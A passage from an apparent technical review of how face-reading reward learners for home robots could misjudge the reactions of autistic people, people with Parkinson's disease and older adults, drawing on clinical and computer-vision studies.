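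Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, showed emotional videos to 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic children while software analyzed their faces. Children with more alexithymic traits showed less expression, while autistic traits, IQ and sex made no clear difference. The link was with negative expressions in particular, which a robot most needs to notice when it has done something wrong. In a later study of undergraduates, Trevisan again found that people with more alexithymic traits showed less spontaneous emotion, as did people with more symptoms of depression.

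With only 34 children, the first study could have missed a moderate effect of autism itself. It also doesn't show whether the children with alexithymia felt less or showed less of what they felt. Asking them may not answer this, since alexithymia makes feelings hard to report. This is a problem for robot designers, who might otherwise use people's own ratings of their feelings to learn what their expressions mean.

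### Different movements for the same emotion

Two people's expressions can be equally strong and still consist of different movements. *Mismatching Expressions* (Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences in 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults matched for age, sex and IQ. Each participant posed each of three emotions (anger, happiness and sadness) 16 times in silence, following a series of beeps, and 16 times while saying a set sentence. This produced 4,896 recordings.

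An iPhone's depth camera projected more than 30,000 invisible dots onto each face, and software scored 44 facial movements from 0 to 1 throughout each recording. The researchers then tested whether the groups differed in each movement after allowing for each person's score on an alexithymia questionnaire. The main differences that remained were these:

| Emotion | Weaker in autistic participants | Stronger in autistic participants |
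|---|---|---|
| Anger | Lowering of the brows | Raising of the upper lip |
| Happiness | Smiling, raising of the cheeks, narrowing of the eyes | Puckering of the lips |
| Sadness | Pulling down of the lip corners (while speaking) | Raising of the upper lip |

The groups differed most in how they expressed happiness. At the height of the silent expressions, they differed in 20 of the 44 movements for happiness, two for anger and one for sadness. The researchers had also expected autistic participants' faces to move more jerkily, as earlier studies had found for autistic people's arms and heads, but they found this only around the mouth and parts of the nose in silent expressions of anger.

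People with more alexithymic traits made angry and happy expressions that were less distinct from each other. When they spoke angrily, their faces showed more of the movements of a smile, and when they spoke happily, the corners of their mouths turned down more. In a follow-up analysis, alexithymia helped predict how distinct the two expressions were, but autistic traits did not.

The controls for face shape and alexithymia are both imperfect. Autistic and non-autistic faces may differ slightly in shape, so Keating and colleagues transferred every recording to the same digital head before measuring jerkiness. But the scores for the 44 movements came directly from Apple's face-tracking software, so they are unaffected by face shape only if that software separates shape from movement well. The groups' average alexithymia scores were far apart (62 and 43 on a scale from 20 to 100), so the correction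 for alexithymia depends more on the statistical model than it would if the researchers had matched people with equal scores.

If the same differences appear in everyday reactions, a learner could underweight an autistic person's reactions even when their face moves as much as anyone's. Suppose the learner measures displeasure by giving lowered brows a weight of 0.8 and a raised upper lip a weight of 0.2. One person shows displeasure with a brow movement of 1 and a lip movement of 0.5, scoring 0.9. Another shows it with a brow movement of 0.5 and a lip movement of 1, scoring 0.6. Multiplying the second person's scores by 1.5 would make the two equal, but it would also magnify every brow movement that person makes while concentrating, so the learner needs different weights instead.

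It is uncertain whether everyday reactions differ in this way, because the participants were posing. Keating and colleagues point out that the groups may differ more when they pose than when they react spontaneously. In an earlier experiment, observers had more trouble recognizing happy expressions from autistic adults than from non-autistic adults when the expressions were posed, but not when they were spontaneous. In Trevisan's meta-analysis, by contrast, the average gap was larger for unprompted expressions (0.38) than for requested ones (0.16). But that comparison mixes many kinds of task, and the unprompted expressions include those of young children at play, many of whom had an intellectual disability. Posed recordings may therefore overstate or understate the difference in everyday reactions, and designers should not rely on them to estimate its size.

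### How well observers read autistic expressions

Most studies of how autistic people's expressions look to others have used only non-autistic judges, who may be unfamiliar with such expressions. Brewer and colleagues therefore recruited observers from both groups. They filmed 16 autistic and 17 non-autistic adults posing six emotions in three ways. The posers made the expression, then tried to make it clear enough for the experimenter to guess, and then made it while watching themselves on a screen used as a mirror. Fifteen of the autistic and 12 of the non-autistic posers agreed to let other participants see their faces. The researchers took one still image from each of their recordings and showed each image for 0.8 seconds to 14 autistic and 13 non-autistic observers, who chose which of the six emotions it showed.

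Observers correctly identified 54% of non-autistic people's expressions and 51% of autistic people's, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The difference between the groups was small but statistically significant (p = 0.027). It appeared largest for happiness. When people simply posed the expressions, non-autistic observers recognized 88% of non-autistic people's happy faces and 67% of autistic people's, but the study was too small to establish that the difference was greater for happiness than for other emotions.

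Autistic observers had no detectable advantage in recognizing expressions on autistic faces. Brewer and colleagues conclude that autistic people's expressions differ in individual ways, with no shared style. Consistent with this, six autistic people who saw their own photographs recognized 63% of their own expressions but only 50% of other autistic people's. However, four non-autistic people showed a similar gap, so familiarity with one's own face may partly explain the result.

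Autistic and non-autistic posers benefited about equally from the mirror and from the request to communicate clearly. If autistic posers had merely been unaware of how their faces looked, the mirror should have helped them more. Brewer and colleagues infer that autistic posers' internal picture of each expression differs from other people's. But they could not separate the effects of autism from those of alexithymia. Still images also omit the timing of an expression, which a robot with a video camera could use.

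Other studies have given conflicting results. In one that Brewer and colleagues cite, non-autistic judges recognized autistic adults' anger better than other people's, but their happiness worse. *Non-Autistic Adults Can Recognize Posed Autistic Facial Expressions*, a 2023 paper that Brewer later coauthored, counts against any claim that autistic faces are unreadable. It is compatible with the earlier result, since 51% is far above chance.

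### Where the misunderstanding arises

In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ, so it is wrong to attribute the failure entirely to the autistic person. He called this the double empathy problem. In other accounts, the difficulty lies in how autistic people produce expressions. For example, autistic people may have a different internal picture of what an expression should look like, or they may get fewer chances to learn expressions because faces hold their attention less in infancy.

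*Facial Expression Production and Recognition in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Keating and Cook, 2020) reviews evidence that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty recognizing each other's expressions. The meta-analysis is also consistent with a mismatch. One of the largest differences it found was in how natural the expressions looked, which depends on the observer's idea of what is natural, and it found no reliable difference in intensity. In the motion-capture study, Keating and colleagues measured differences that might explain why the two groups misread each other, but they did not show those expressions to observers, so nobody yet knows whether the differences cause the misunderstanding.

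One possible explanation is that people interpret others' expressions by comparing them with their own. Among the non-autistic participants in the motion-capture study, those who moved their faces more consistently from one attempt to the next were better at recognizing emotions in moving faces. Consistency accounted for 42% of the variation in their accuracy, although that figure could easily be too high because the group had only 26 people. No measured feature of autistic participants' own expressions predicted how well they recognized emotions. The explanation may therefore account for non-autistic people's difficulty with autistic faces better than for autistic people's difficulty with non-autistic faces.

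The best evidence that autistic people have difficulty producing facial expressions is Brewer's finding that autistic observers read autistic faces no better than non-autistic observers did. This counts against a shared autistic style of expression, but people with highly individual expressions and those around them can still misread each other. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a modest advantage for autistic observers.

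A learner trained on non-autistic faces is much like an observer who has met only non-autistic people. Adding more autistic people to the training data would largely solve the problem if they shared a style of expression. If their expressions are individual, more varied data would help less, and the learner would need examples from the person it serves. The motion-capture study supports a mixture of the two, since it found both average differences between the groups and more variation among the autistic participants.

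### Masking

The meta-analysis found a smaller gap between autistic and non-autistic people in studies of older participants and of those with higher IQs. Elina Birmingham, who led the research, suggested in an interview for *People with autism sometimes give ambiguous looks* (DeWeerdt, 2019) that autistic people may develop strategies for producing more typical expressions as they gain experience. In a related behavior called masking, many autistic people deliberately hide autistic traits, for instance by imitating the expressions that others expect.

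This is indirect evidence of masking. The analysis compared different people in different studies, and the younger groups more often had an intellectual disability. Spontaneous expressions might also become more typical with age without deliberate effort.

Masking affects a learning robot much as a display rule does, since the robot can mistake a smile given because it is expected for approval. If the person stops masking when tired, the mapping the robot learned in the morning may fail in the evening.

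Masking can also make a system look fairer than it is. Participants who mask in front of researchers will seem easy to read during a laboratory test, and the robot may not begin to misread them until it is in their home. A robot that responds best to conventional expressions also gives its owner a reason to keep performing them at home.

### What a learner trained on non-autistic faces would get wrong

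The learner can go wrong when software converts the video into action units, or later, when the mapping converts those into an evaluation. *Hugging Rain Man* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in the conversion to action units. Two experts coded about 10,000 frames of video of seven autistic children, and the researchers compared this coding with the output of OpenFace and another free program, Py-Feat. They used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a program finds most of the movements that are there and reports few that are not. Both programs averaged only about 0.3, although the experts agreed well with each other.

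OpenFace scored 0.58 for raised lip corners (AU12) and 0.41 for lowered brows (AU4), but only 0.11 for a raised upper lip (AU10). In the motion-capture study, autistic adults raised the upper lip more than others did when expressing anger and sadness. A learner that relied on OpenFace might therefore miss the movement it most needed to detect.

The test does not show that autism caused the errors. Ji and colleagues did not run the same comparison on non-autistic children, and both programs had learned mainly from adult faces. F1 scores also tend to be low for rare movements.

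To provide better training data, the researchers built a dataset of about 130,000 expert-coded frames from 66 autistic and 32 non-autistic children aged 2 to 12. The best of six models trained on it averaged 0.52 on children it had not seen, and reached 0.70 for lowered brows. No model scored above 0.31 for the raised upper lip. The earlier test used different frames, so comparing the scores gives only a rough idea of the improvement.

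Ji and colleagues also report that autistic children combined facial movements in more varied ways. Some of that variety may come from how the researchers built the dataset. They selected the most expressive clips, especially those that looked atypical, and coded about 1,500 frames for each autistic child but 900 for each non-autistic child. More children and more frames will produce more combinations even if the two groups behave alike.

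Evidence about baselines is especially limited. According to *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments in ASD*, a review of automated methods, a study of 34 children who watched videos found a difference between the groups only in neutral expression. But the software classified an expression as "neutral" when it recognized no emotion, so the finding provides little evidence about how a person's face looks at rest.

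The table sorts the likely errors by the part of the face model that they affect.

| Part of the model | Finding | Error the learner would make | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Slight differences in face shape | Takes a resting face for an expression | Inferred |
| Gain | Some people react rarely, others very strongly | Underweights the first and overstates the second | Inferred |
| Noise | Software misses or wrongly reports many movements | Learns from unreliable readings | Observed in seven autistic children, with no comparison group |
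| Noise | Faces may move with concentration or worry | Treats effort as a reaction to the robot | Inferred |
| Mapping | Less brow movement in anger, less cheek movement in smiles | Overlooks annoyance and discounts real smiles | Inferred from posed expressions |
| Mapping | Alexithymia makes anger and happiness look more alike | Confuses disapproval with approval | Inferred from posed expressions |
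| Mapping | Masking produces expected smiles | Counts politeness as praise | Inferred |

Subtracting a person's baseline and rescaling their expressions would address only the first two rows, and the second only partly, because rescaling cannot recover a reaction that never appeared. The mapping errors are harder to fix with a single setting for autistic users, since some pucker when they smile, some show very little expression and some show a great deal. This variation is a good reason to build personalized models, as some researchers have done for autistic children who work with robots.

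## Parkinson's disease and reduced facial movement

Parkinson's disease makes movements slower and smaller throughout the body, including the face. In the United States, it affects about 0.6% of people in their sixties and 2.9% of those over 85, according to *Emergence and evolution of social self-management of Parkinson's disease*. Clinicians call the reduced facial movement hypomimia, or masking. It resembles the low gain in the earlier examples, because many people with Parkinson's seem to feel emotions as strongly as anyone else but show them less. But the disease also changes the resting face, weakens some expressions more than others and progresses over time, so a robot's designer could not correct for hypomimia with a single fixed number.

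### What hypomimia looks like and what causes it

Reduced blinking is often the first sign of hypomimia, the reduced facial movement seen in Parkinson's disease. Later the mouth moves less and spontaneous smiles become less frequent, and in severe cases the lips stay parted at rest. *The Story behind the Mask*, a review by Bianchini, Rinaldi and colleagues (2024), also describes widened eyes and flattened folds between the nose and mouth. Most symptoms of Parkinson's are worse on one side of the body, but hypomimia usually affects both sides of the face. Only about 5% of patients have it on one side, according to *Investigating smiling asymmetries in Parkinson's disease through the whistle–smile reflex*.

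Parkinson's disease destroys nerve cells that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start movements and control their size and speed. *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* explains that the disease damages a circuit between the basal ganglia and the cortex, and that spontaneous expressions depend heavily on this circuit. Deliberate expressions partly use other pathways.

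Loss of dopamine does not fully explain the reduction in facial movement. In *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson's disease*, Novotny, Tykalova and colleagues (2022) compared patients' facial movements with brain scans that show how many dopamine-producing nerve endings remain. The strongest correlation was 0.32, for movement of the lower lip, which means the scan results account for about 10% of the variation in that movement between patients. Bianchini and colleagues conclude that mood and cognitive decline may also contribute.

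### How clinicians score it and how common it is

Clinicians usually score hypomimia with one item of the Movement Disorder Society's Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale.

| Score | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| 0, normal | Normal expression |
| 1, slight | Less blinking |
| 2, mild | Also less movement around the mouth, such as fewer spontaneous smiles |
| 3, moderate | Lips parted some of the time at rest |
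| 4, severe | Lips parted most of the time at rest |

A score of 1 may make little difference to a robot that learns from faces, because only blinking has changed. At a score of 2, the person also starts to smile less, so the robot has fewer smiles to learn from. But a designer can't convert these scores into gains. Koyak, Menzel and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*, point out that the steps between scores are not necessarily equal and that raters often disagree.

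Up to 92% of patients develop hypomimia (reduced facial movement) at some point, but that estimate comes from simple clinical ratings. To measure how common it is at the start of the disease, Novotny and colleagues filmed 91 newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any medication, and 75 healthy people of similar age, talking freely. Software tracked how much the mouth, jaw, eyebrows and other areas moved, and how much the wrinkles on the forehead and nose changed. Clinicians judged that 45% of the patients had hypomimia. The video analysis detected it in 57%, using a threshold that fewer than 5% of the healthy people crossed. The mouth was the area most often affected.

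The software also distinguished patients from healthy people with 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for the clinical ratings. These figures measure how well each method detects Parkinson's, not how accurately it measures hypomimia. A patient with normal facial movement who is classified as healthy counts as an error, even if the method judged their face correctly.

Clinical judgment and video analysis agreed on whether a patient had hypomimia in only 55% of cases, and about 49% agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each method found it. The software found hypomimia in 26 patients whom the clinical rater considered unaffected, and did not find it in 15 whom the rater considered affected. A robot's designer therefore shouldn't treat either a medical record or a single video score as a reliable measure of someone's expressivity.

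The choice of software matters too. Koyak and colleagues used a phone or tablet with a depth sensor to record 34 patients and 36 healthy people making facial movements on request. Their best model gave a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person 83% of the time. Models that used OpenFace's action units did no better than guessing. However, the depth-sensor software chose the frames for both kinds of model, which may have put OpenFace at a disadvantage.

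### Weaker smiles, but not always weaker frowns

People normally copy a little of the expression they see on someone else's face. Livingstone, Vezer and colleagues (2016), in *Deficits in the Mimicry of Facial Expressions in Parkinson's Disease*, measured this spontaneous mimicry in 27 people with the disease and 28 without it. Participants watched videos of actors speaking and singing with different emotions while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles that pull up the corners of the mouth, draw the brows together and raise the brows.

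When the actors looked happy, the smiling muscle's activity rose by 0.50 in the comparison group and by 0.02 in the patients. These figures are measured in units of each person's usual variation at that electrode, so they are closer to the ratio of gain to noise, g/σ, than to gain alone. The patients' average response was too small to distinguish from no response. Amplifying a signal like this would mostly amplify noise, and a better camera would not help much if the muscle hardly responds.

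Parkinson's weakened smiles much more than frowns. When the actors looked sad or afraid, the muscle that draws the brows together responded about equally in the patients and the comparison group. The forehead muscle, however, responded less to sadness in the patients (0.05, compared with 0.21 in the comparison group).

The patients' smiling muscles also started to respond later, after 1.14 seconds on average, versus 0.79 seconds in the comparison group. This delay is less certain than the difference in strength, because it passed the usual significance threshold only in a one-sided test and the researchers found no delay in the other two muscles.

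These patients had taken their medication about an hour earlier, and their average clinical score for facial expression was only 1.07. A person can therefore look nearly normal to a clinician and still hardly return a smile. But copying an actor's expression is different from reacting to something personally important. *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease* describes an experiment in which researchers gave participants a surprise gift. Of the patients, 73% smiled, compared with 84% of the healthy participants, a much smaller gap than the muscle recordings would suggest. Only 36% of the patients smiled in a way that also wrinkled the corners of their eyes, which many researchers consider a sign of real pleasure. A robot that counted only such smiles as approval would miss most of the patients who liked the gift.

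According to Bianchini and colleagues, early research found that people with Parkinson's could imitate facial expressions fairly well, but some later studies found that they could not. This disagreement is a problem for any system that adjusts to a person by having them pose expressions, as the neckband of Parreira and colleagues did. Such a system will overestimate the gain of someone with Parkinson's who can smile broadly on request but rarely does so spontaneously.

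Patients may also find it harder to put on an expression they don't feel. *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* reports that patients asked to smile while smelling something foul were less able than other people to hide their disgust. If the same is true of everyday politeness, a robot would have fewer insincere smiles to misread, and the smiles it did see from these patients might be rare but fairly trustworthy.

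### What patients feel

A designer who wants to correct for hypomimia has to assume that the person's feelings are stronger than their face suggests. Most of the evidence supports this. In *Minding the gap between experience and expression*, a doctoral thesis at McGill University, Schwartz (2015) showed 17 patients with Parkinson's disease and 20 healthy people of similar age film clips meant to make them feel happy, tender, sad or afraid. Participants chose the main emotion they had felt and rated its strength from 0 to 6. For each emotion, the two groups' average ratings differed by less than 0.3 points.

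The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate difference, but Schwartz cites three earlier film experiments with the same result. In two of them, patients showed less emotion on their faces but reported feeling as much. Another study asked 37 patients about their emotional lives in general. They described their feelings as no less intense than other people's but said they expressed them less, and their friends and relatives agreed that they were less expressive.

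However, in one experiment that Schwartz reviews, 14 patients rated exciting pictures as less arousing than healthy participants did. Feelings may also differ from patient to patient, because depression and apathy (a loss of interest and motivation) are common in Parkinson's. A person with apathy may truly care less whether the robot brings the right cup, so the robot should not amplify their weak reactions.

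Hypomimia can occur without depression. All the patients in the muscle experiment scored below the researchers' threshold for moderate depression, and the gap in smiling remained after adjusting for depression scores. Novotny and colleagues found no link between depression and facial movement in their patients either, although they had excluded anyone who was moderately depressed, which made a link harder to find. However, Bianchini and colleagues describe two studies in which patients with more hypomimia were also more apathetic.

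Asking patients with still faces is the simplest way to find out whether they feel strongly. Most people with Parkinson's can probably report how much they liked something, unless they also have alexithymia, which makes it hard to identify and describe feelings. Their answers could help a robot learn how their faces look when they are pleased or annoyed.

### How observers misjudge patients

The more masked a patient's face is, the more other people think the patient is depressed, apathetic, anxious or bored, whatever the patient is really like. *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* reports that both clinicians and laypeople make this mistake.

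In a 2009 experiment described by Schwartz, Hemmesch and colleagues showed 58 older adults videos of 12 patients talking about a good experience. The researchers filtered the sound so that observers could hear the tone of voice but not the words. Half the patients had more facial masking and half had less, but the two groups were similar in age, disease severity, and self-rated extraversion and anxiety. Observers were less interested in getting to know the women with more masking and expected less support from them. Masking made no such difference for men, perhaps because people expect women to be more expressive.

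Professional training does not remove the bias. When 284 health practitioners in the United States and Taiwan watched clips of patient interviews, they judged patients with more masking to be more depressed, less sociable and less mentally capable. The bias was again stronger against women, especially American women. Experience may help a little, as *Reformulating Psychological Difficulties in People with Parkinson's Disease* reports that experienced professionals are less likely than novices to misjudge one trait, how prone patients are to worry. A team that hires clinicians to label training videos should still check the labels against what the patients report.

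Observers in those experiments judged personality. Schwartz also tested whether observers could tell what patients were feeling at a particular moment, which is closer to what a reward learner does. Ten young women watched silent 30-second clips of the participants' faces, recorded during the films, and chose an emotion for each. The women were about equally accurate for patients and healthy people, but they made different mistakes. When patients felt tender, the women thought they were sad 32% of the time, compared with 10% for healthy participants.

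The table shows the rewards Schwartz's results would produce if a learner scored the observers' choices as +1 for "happy" or "tender", 0 for "neutral", and −1 for "sad", "fear", "anger" or "disgust".

| What the person felt | Read as negative: patients | Read as negative: healthy people | Average reward: patients | Average reward: healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 35% | 21% | +0.06 | +0.39 |
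| Tender | 62% | 26% | −0.50 | +0.13 |
| Sad | 55% | 48% | −0.39 | −0.32 |
| Afraid | 64% | 44% | −0.52 | −0.16 |

For healthy people, the average reward is 0.50 higher for the two pleasant emotions than for the two unpleasant ones. For patients, the difference is 0.24, and the whole range of rewards is lower. In the face model, patients have about half the gain of healthy people and a more negative baseline. A learner that used these rewards would treat patients as disliking nearly everything.

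Part of the shift could come from the list of answers, which contained four negative emotions but only two positive ones. An observer who guessed at random would produce an average reward of −0.29. Many emotion classifiers have the same imbalance, with happiness as the only clearly positive category alongside anger, disgust, fear and sadness. If such a classifier misreads masked faces and its errors are spread across the categories, a learner that converts emotions into rewards will record disapproval that nobody expressed.

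Contrary to most other research, Schwartz's observers rated the patients' emotions as more intense overall than the healthy participants'. Female patients looked more intense than healthy women (3.16 compared with 2.29 out of 6), but male patients looked less intense than healthy men (1.50 compared with 1.84). Schwartz suggests that patients may be less able to tone down negative expressions, and notes that most earlier studies measured muscle movements rather than overall impressions. With only 17 patients, a few unusually expressive women could also have raised the average. A diagnosis of Parkinson's does not always mean a still face, so amplifying every patient's expressions would be a mistake, as it would be with autistic people.

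### Why facial paralysis is different

Facial paralysis can also leave one or both sides of the face almost motionless. It may be present from birth, as in Moebius syndrome, or follow an illness or injury. People who have it often compensate with a livelier voice, more gestures and more explicit words, so those who know them can still tell how they feel. Parkinson's makes such compensation harder because it also affects the muscles of the voice and trunk, as *Emergence and evolution of social self-management of Parkinson's disease* points out. A robot that used tone of voice or posture might therefore learn well from someone with facial paralysis but still give too little weight to the reactions of someone with Parkinson's.

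### Changes over a day and over years

Many people with Parkinson's take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. As each dose takes effect and wears off, patients can alternate between an "on" state, in which they move more easily, and an "off" state, in which symptoms return. If their facial expressivity changes too, a robot that measured it only once could misjudge their reactions a few hours later.

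Abrami, Gunzler and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Computer Vision Assessment of Hypomimia in Parkinson Disease*, filmed the same patients on and off medication. A neurologist saw at least some masking in 88% of the off sessions and 70% of the on sessions. The researchers' software, trained on online videos of people with and without Parkinson's, detected more masking in the off state for 22 of 35 patients. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a change.

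Other studies have also found that medication helps. Bianchini and colleagues describe one in which clinicians gave 89 patients lower masking scores on medication than off it. They warn, however, that the raters in most such studies were not blinded to whether patients were on or off medication, so they may have seen the improvement they expected. Medication probably makes many patients' faces livelier, but researchers have not established by how much.

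Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's gain is 0.5 when on and 0.25 when off. A failure worth −2 to them then moves their face to −1 in the on state and −0.5 in the off state. A robot that learned the gain in the on state divides both by 0.5, so it reads the failure correctly as −2 in the on state but as −1 in the off state. If it makes breakfast before the morning dose takes effect and tidies up in the afternoon, when the patient is on, it will infer that the patient minds burnt toast half as much as a misplaced book, even if both annoy them equally. Watching for more days will not correct the mistake, because the robot always sees reactions to breakfast in the off state and reactions to tidying in the on state.

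Levodopa can increase facial expression, but it sometimes also causes dyskinesia, or involuntary movements. Livingstone and colleagues had to discard one patient's forehead recordings for this reason. A robot could mistake such movements for strong reactions at the same time that the person's real expressions are easiest to see.

Hypomimia usually gets worse over the years, so a stored gain will tend to become too high, and the learner will give the person less and less influence. Koyak and colleagues note that hypomimia can precede diagnosis by up to ten years in people with a sleep disorder that is often an early sign of Parkinson's. Some owners will therefore not know about the change, and a robot's designer can't rely on them to report it.

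Few researchers have followed the same people's faces for long. Abrami and colleagues ran their software on seven interviews that the actor Alan Alda gave between 1974 and 2019, and it correctly distinguished the four recorded before his Parkinson's diagnosis from the three recorded after it. But Alda was 38 in the first interview and 83 in the last, so the software may have responded partly to his age or to changes in video quality. The experiment does not show how quickly a robot's estimate of someone's gain would go out of date.

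### Errors a robot would make

A robot trained on healthy people would underestimate the reactions of most people with masked faces, and it might miss approval more than disapproval. For example, a patient might have a gain of 1 for bad events and 0.1 for good ones, which is roughly the pattern in the muscle recordings. A failure that the patient rates −2 would then show on the face as −2, but a success rated +2 would show as only +0.2. The robot could still learn what to avoid, but it could hardly tell a success from a neutral event. If half of its actions succeeded and half failed, it would record an average of −0.9 when the patient's evaluations averaged 0. A robot that adds up rewards may then learn to leave the patient alone.

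The robot may also mistake the resting face for a reaction. Koyak and colleagues found that the outer eyebrows of Parkinson's patients sat slightly higher at rest than those of healthy people, though this result needs confirmation. A face with raised brows, widened eyes and parted lips resembles surprise or fear, and software could label it that way even when nothing has happened. An annotator might instead see boredom or sadness.

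Low gain makes a wrong baseline more harmful. The learner from the earlier examples flags a failure whenever x is below −1. For a patient with a baseline of −1, a gain of 0.25 and noise of 1, it flags 69% of failures, 50% of neutral events and 31% of successes. For the typical teacher, it flags only about 0.1% of successes. Subtracting the patient's baseline would remove most of these false alarms, but the learner would then catch only 31% of failures.

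Finally, the robot may stop watching too soon. In the muscle experiment, smiles began after an average of 0.79 seconds in healthy people and 1.14 seconds in patients. A robot that counts only reactions beginning within a second of an event would therefore catch the average healthy person's smile but miss the average patient's. If the robot acts again before the smile appears, it may credit the smile to the wrong action. For example, if it hands over the right cup and spills the tea a second later, the patient's smile about the cup could appear just after the spill, and the robot would learn that spilling tea is good. A longer window would catch more late reactions, but it would also make this mistake more common unless the robot pauses between actions.

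## Errors added by face-reading software

A robot works from what software reports about a face, and the software makes errors of its own. The face model used so far combines these errors with the face's own behavior. To separate them, let m be the movement that a careful human coder would find on the face, and x the number that the software reports:

m = b + g·r + e

x = a + h·m + u

Here a is a constant error, such as a frown reported on every resting face, h is the share of the movement that the software registers, and u is random measurement error. Combining the two equations shows that the learner's data have a baseline of a + h·b and a gain of h·g. If someone with Parkinson's disease has a gain of 0.25 and the software registers 60% of their movement, the gain in the learner's data is 0.15.

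The learner can't distinguish a still face from software that misses movement using its readings alone. The difference matters to a designer because better software can improve a, h and u but cannot change the person's own b and g. Finding the source of the problem requires measuring the same faces in another way.

### Older faces

Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, made this comparison for age by testing five freely available models on the FACES database, which holds 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults aged 19 to 80. Each person posed six expressions twice: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. Each model had been trained on one of two large collections of internet photographs, AffectNet or RAF-DB.

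All five models were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. The best model was 92.0% accurate on the younger group and 78.2% on the older group, and the worst was 61.5% accurate on the younger group and 46.8% on the older group.

Part of this gap comes from the faces themselves. When 154 people judged the same photographs, their accuracy was 8.6 points lower on older faces than on younger ones (76% versus 85%), and older judges had no advantage on older faces. A simple program that measured only how far points on the face had moved from their positions in the person's neutral photograph was 8.3 points less accurate on older faces.

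The models' errors were concentrated on particular expressions. The table shows the change in accuracy from young to older faces, in percentage points, when people and models chose from the same six answers.

| Expression | Models trained on AffectNet | Models trained on RAF-DB | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
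| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The first row matters most for a robot, because the robot will usually see a resting face. The AffectNet models labeled 62% of older people's neutral faces sad or angry. Suppose a learner scores happiness as +1, a neutral face as 0, and sadness or anger as −1. An older person with no opinion about the robot would then produce an average reward of about −0.6. This is the constant error a, which affects the robot in the same way as a negative baseline.

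The RAF-DB models recognized most resting faces but often missed fear, disgust and anger on older people's faces. If the learner scores a missed expression as 0, these errors lower the gain for bad events, and the robot records too few negative reactions.

The RAF-DB models' confidence also matched their accuracy less closely on older faces. The average difference was 0.10 to 0.20 on young faces and 0.18 to 0.33 on older ones. A learner like EMPATHIC, which updates its estimates using the network's probabilities, could therefore give too much weight to wrong readings of older people.

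### What causes the age gap, and what refitting costs

The gap remained when Wang allowed for network size, lighting, the strength of the expression and how tightly the software cropped the photograph. However, loosening the crop by adding a 30% margin around each face cut the RAF-DB models' accuracy on young people by 26 to 44 points, and two of the three models stopped recognizing happiness altogether. Switching to a face detector that crops more loosely could therefore reduce accuracy by more than the age gap.

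Wang regards the results as evidence that wrinkles do not cause the gap. The program that measured only the movement of facial points could not detect wrinkles and still did worse on older people, which supports this view. But that program never had to recognize a neutral face, so wrinkles could still explain why the AffectNet models find sadness or anger in older faces at rest.

A network of this kind first converts a photograph into a list of features, and its final layer converts the features into an expression. Wang kept the features fixed and trained new final layers on photographs of 36 people from FACES. The table shows the new layers' accuracy on other people.

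| Model | Trained and tested on young faces | Trained on young, tested on older | Trained and tested on older faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCS (AffectNet) | 98.5% | 87.8% | 93.9% |
| POSTER++ (AffectNet) | 97.6% | 86.6% | 93.7% |
| QCS (RAF-DB) | 96.6% | 78.2% | 89.1% |
| POSTER++ (RAF-DB) | 94.7% | 73.7% | 87.4% |
| NLA (RAF-DB) | 94.2% | 74.5% | 83.2% |

Layers trained on young faces left an age gap of 11 to 21 points, but layers trained on older faces reduced it to 4 points or less. The features therefore already contained most of the information needed to read older faces.

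The gap narrowed partly because the new layers did worse on young people. Wang does not list those scores, but the reported gaps imply that the three RAF-DB models scored at least 3 to 7 points lower on young faces than layers trained on young faces. Training on half young and half older people kept 76% to 94% of the benefit for older people, so it is a sensible first choice for a home with several generations.

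The experiment probably overstates how much refitting would help a robot. The new layers were trained and tested on photographs with the same studio, lighting and poses. Even a layer trained only on young faces raised the accuracy of QCS (RAF-DB) on older people from 62.6% to 78.2%, although the number of possible expressions also fell by one. Some of the original errors may therefore have come from unfamiliar photographs rather than from age. Posed photographs also differ from live reactions, so the 62% figure shows that the fault exists but doesn't measure how often it would occur in a home.

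### Who is in the training data

Older people are almost absent from the photographs that face-reading software learns from. Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, combined AffectNet, RAF-DB and two similar collections and used software to estimate the age, race and gender of the people in them. About 1% of the faces belonged to people over 54, 59% to White people and 62% to men. Laboratory datasets also skew young. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*, examined 26 laboratory datasets of faces, voices, bodies and physiological signals. All but one of the reported mean ages were between 20 and 30.

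Many of the photographs are also posed. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, judged that the expressions in 41% of a sample from AffectNet and RAF-DB were posed, although researchers use both collections as examples of everyday faces. Their criteria were rough (they counted a plain background or a recognizable actor as a sign of posing), but a learner that needs spontaneous reactions has fewer examples than the size of these collections suggests.

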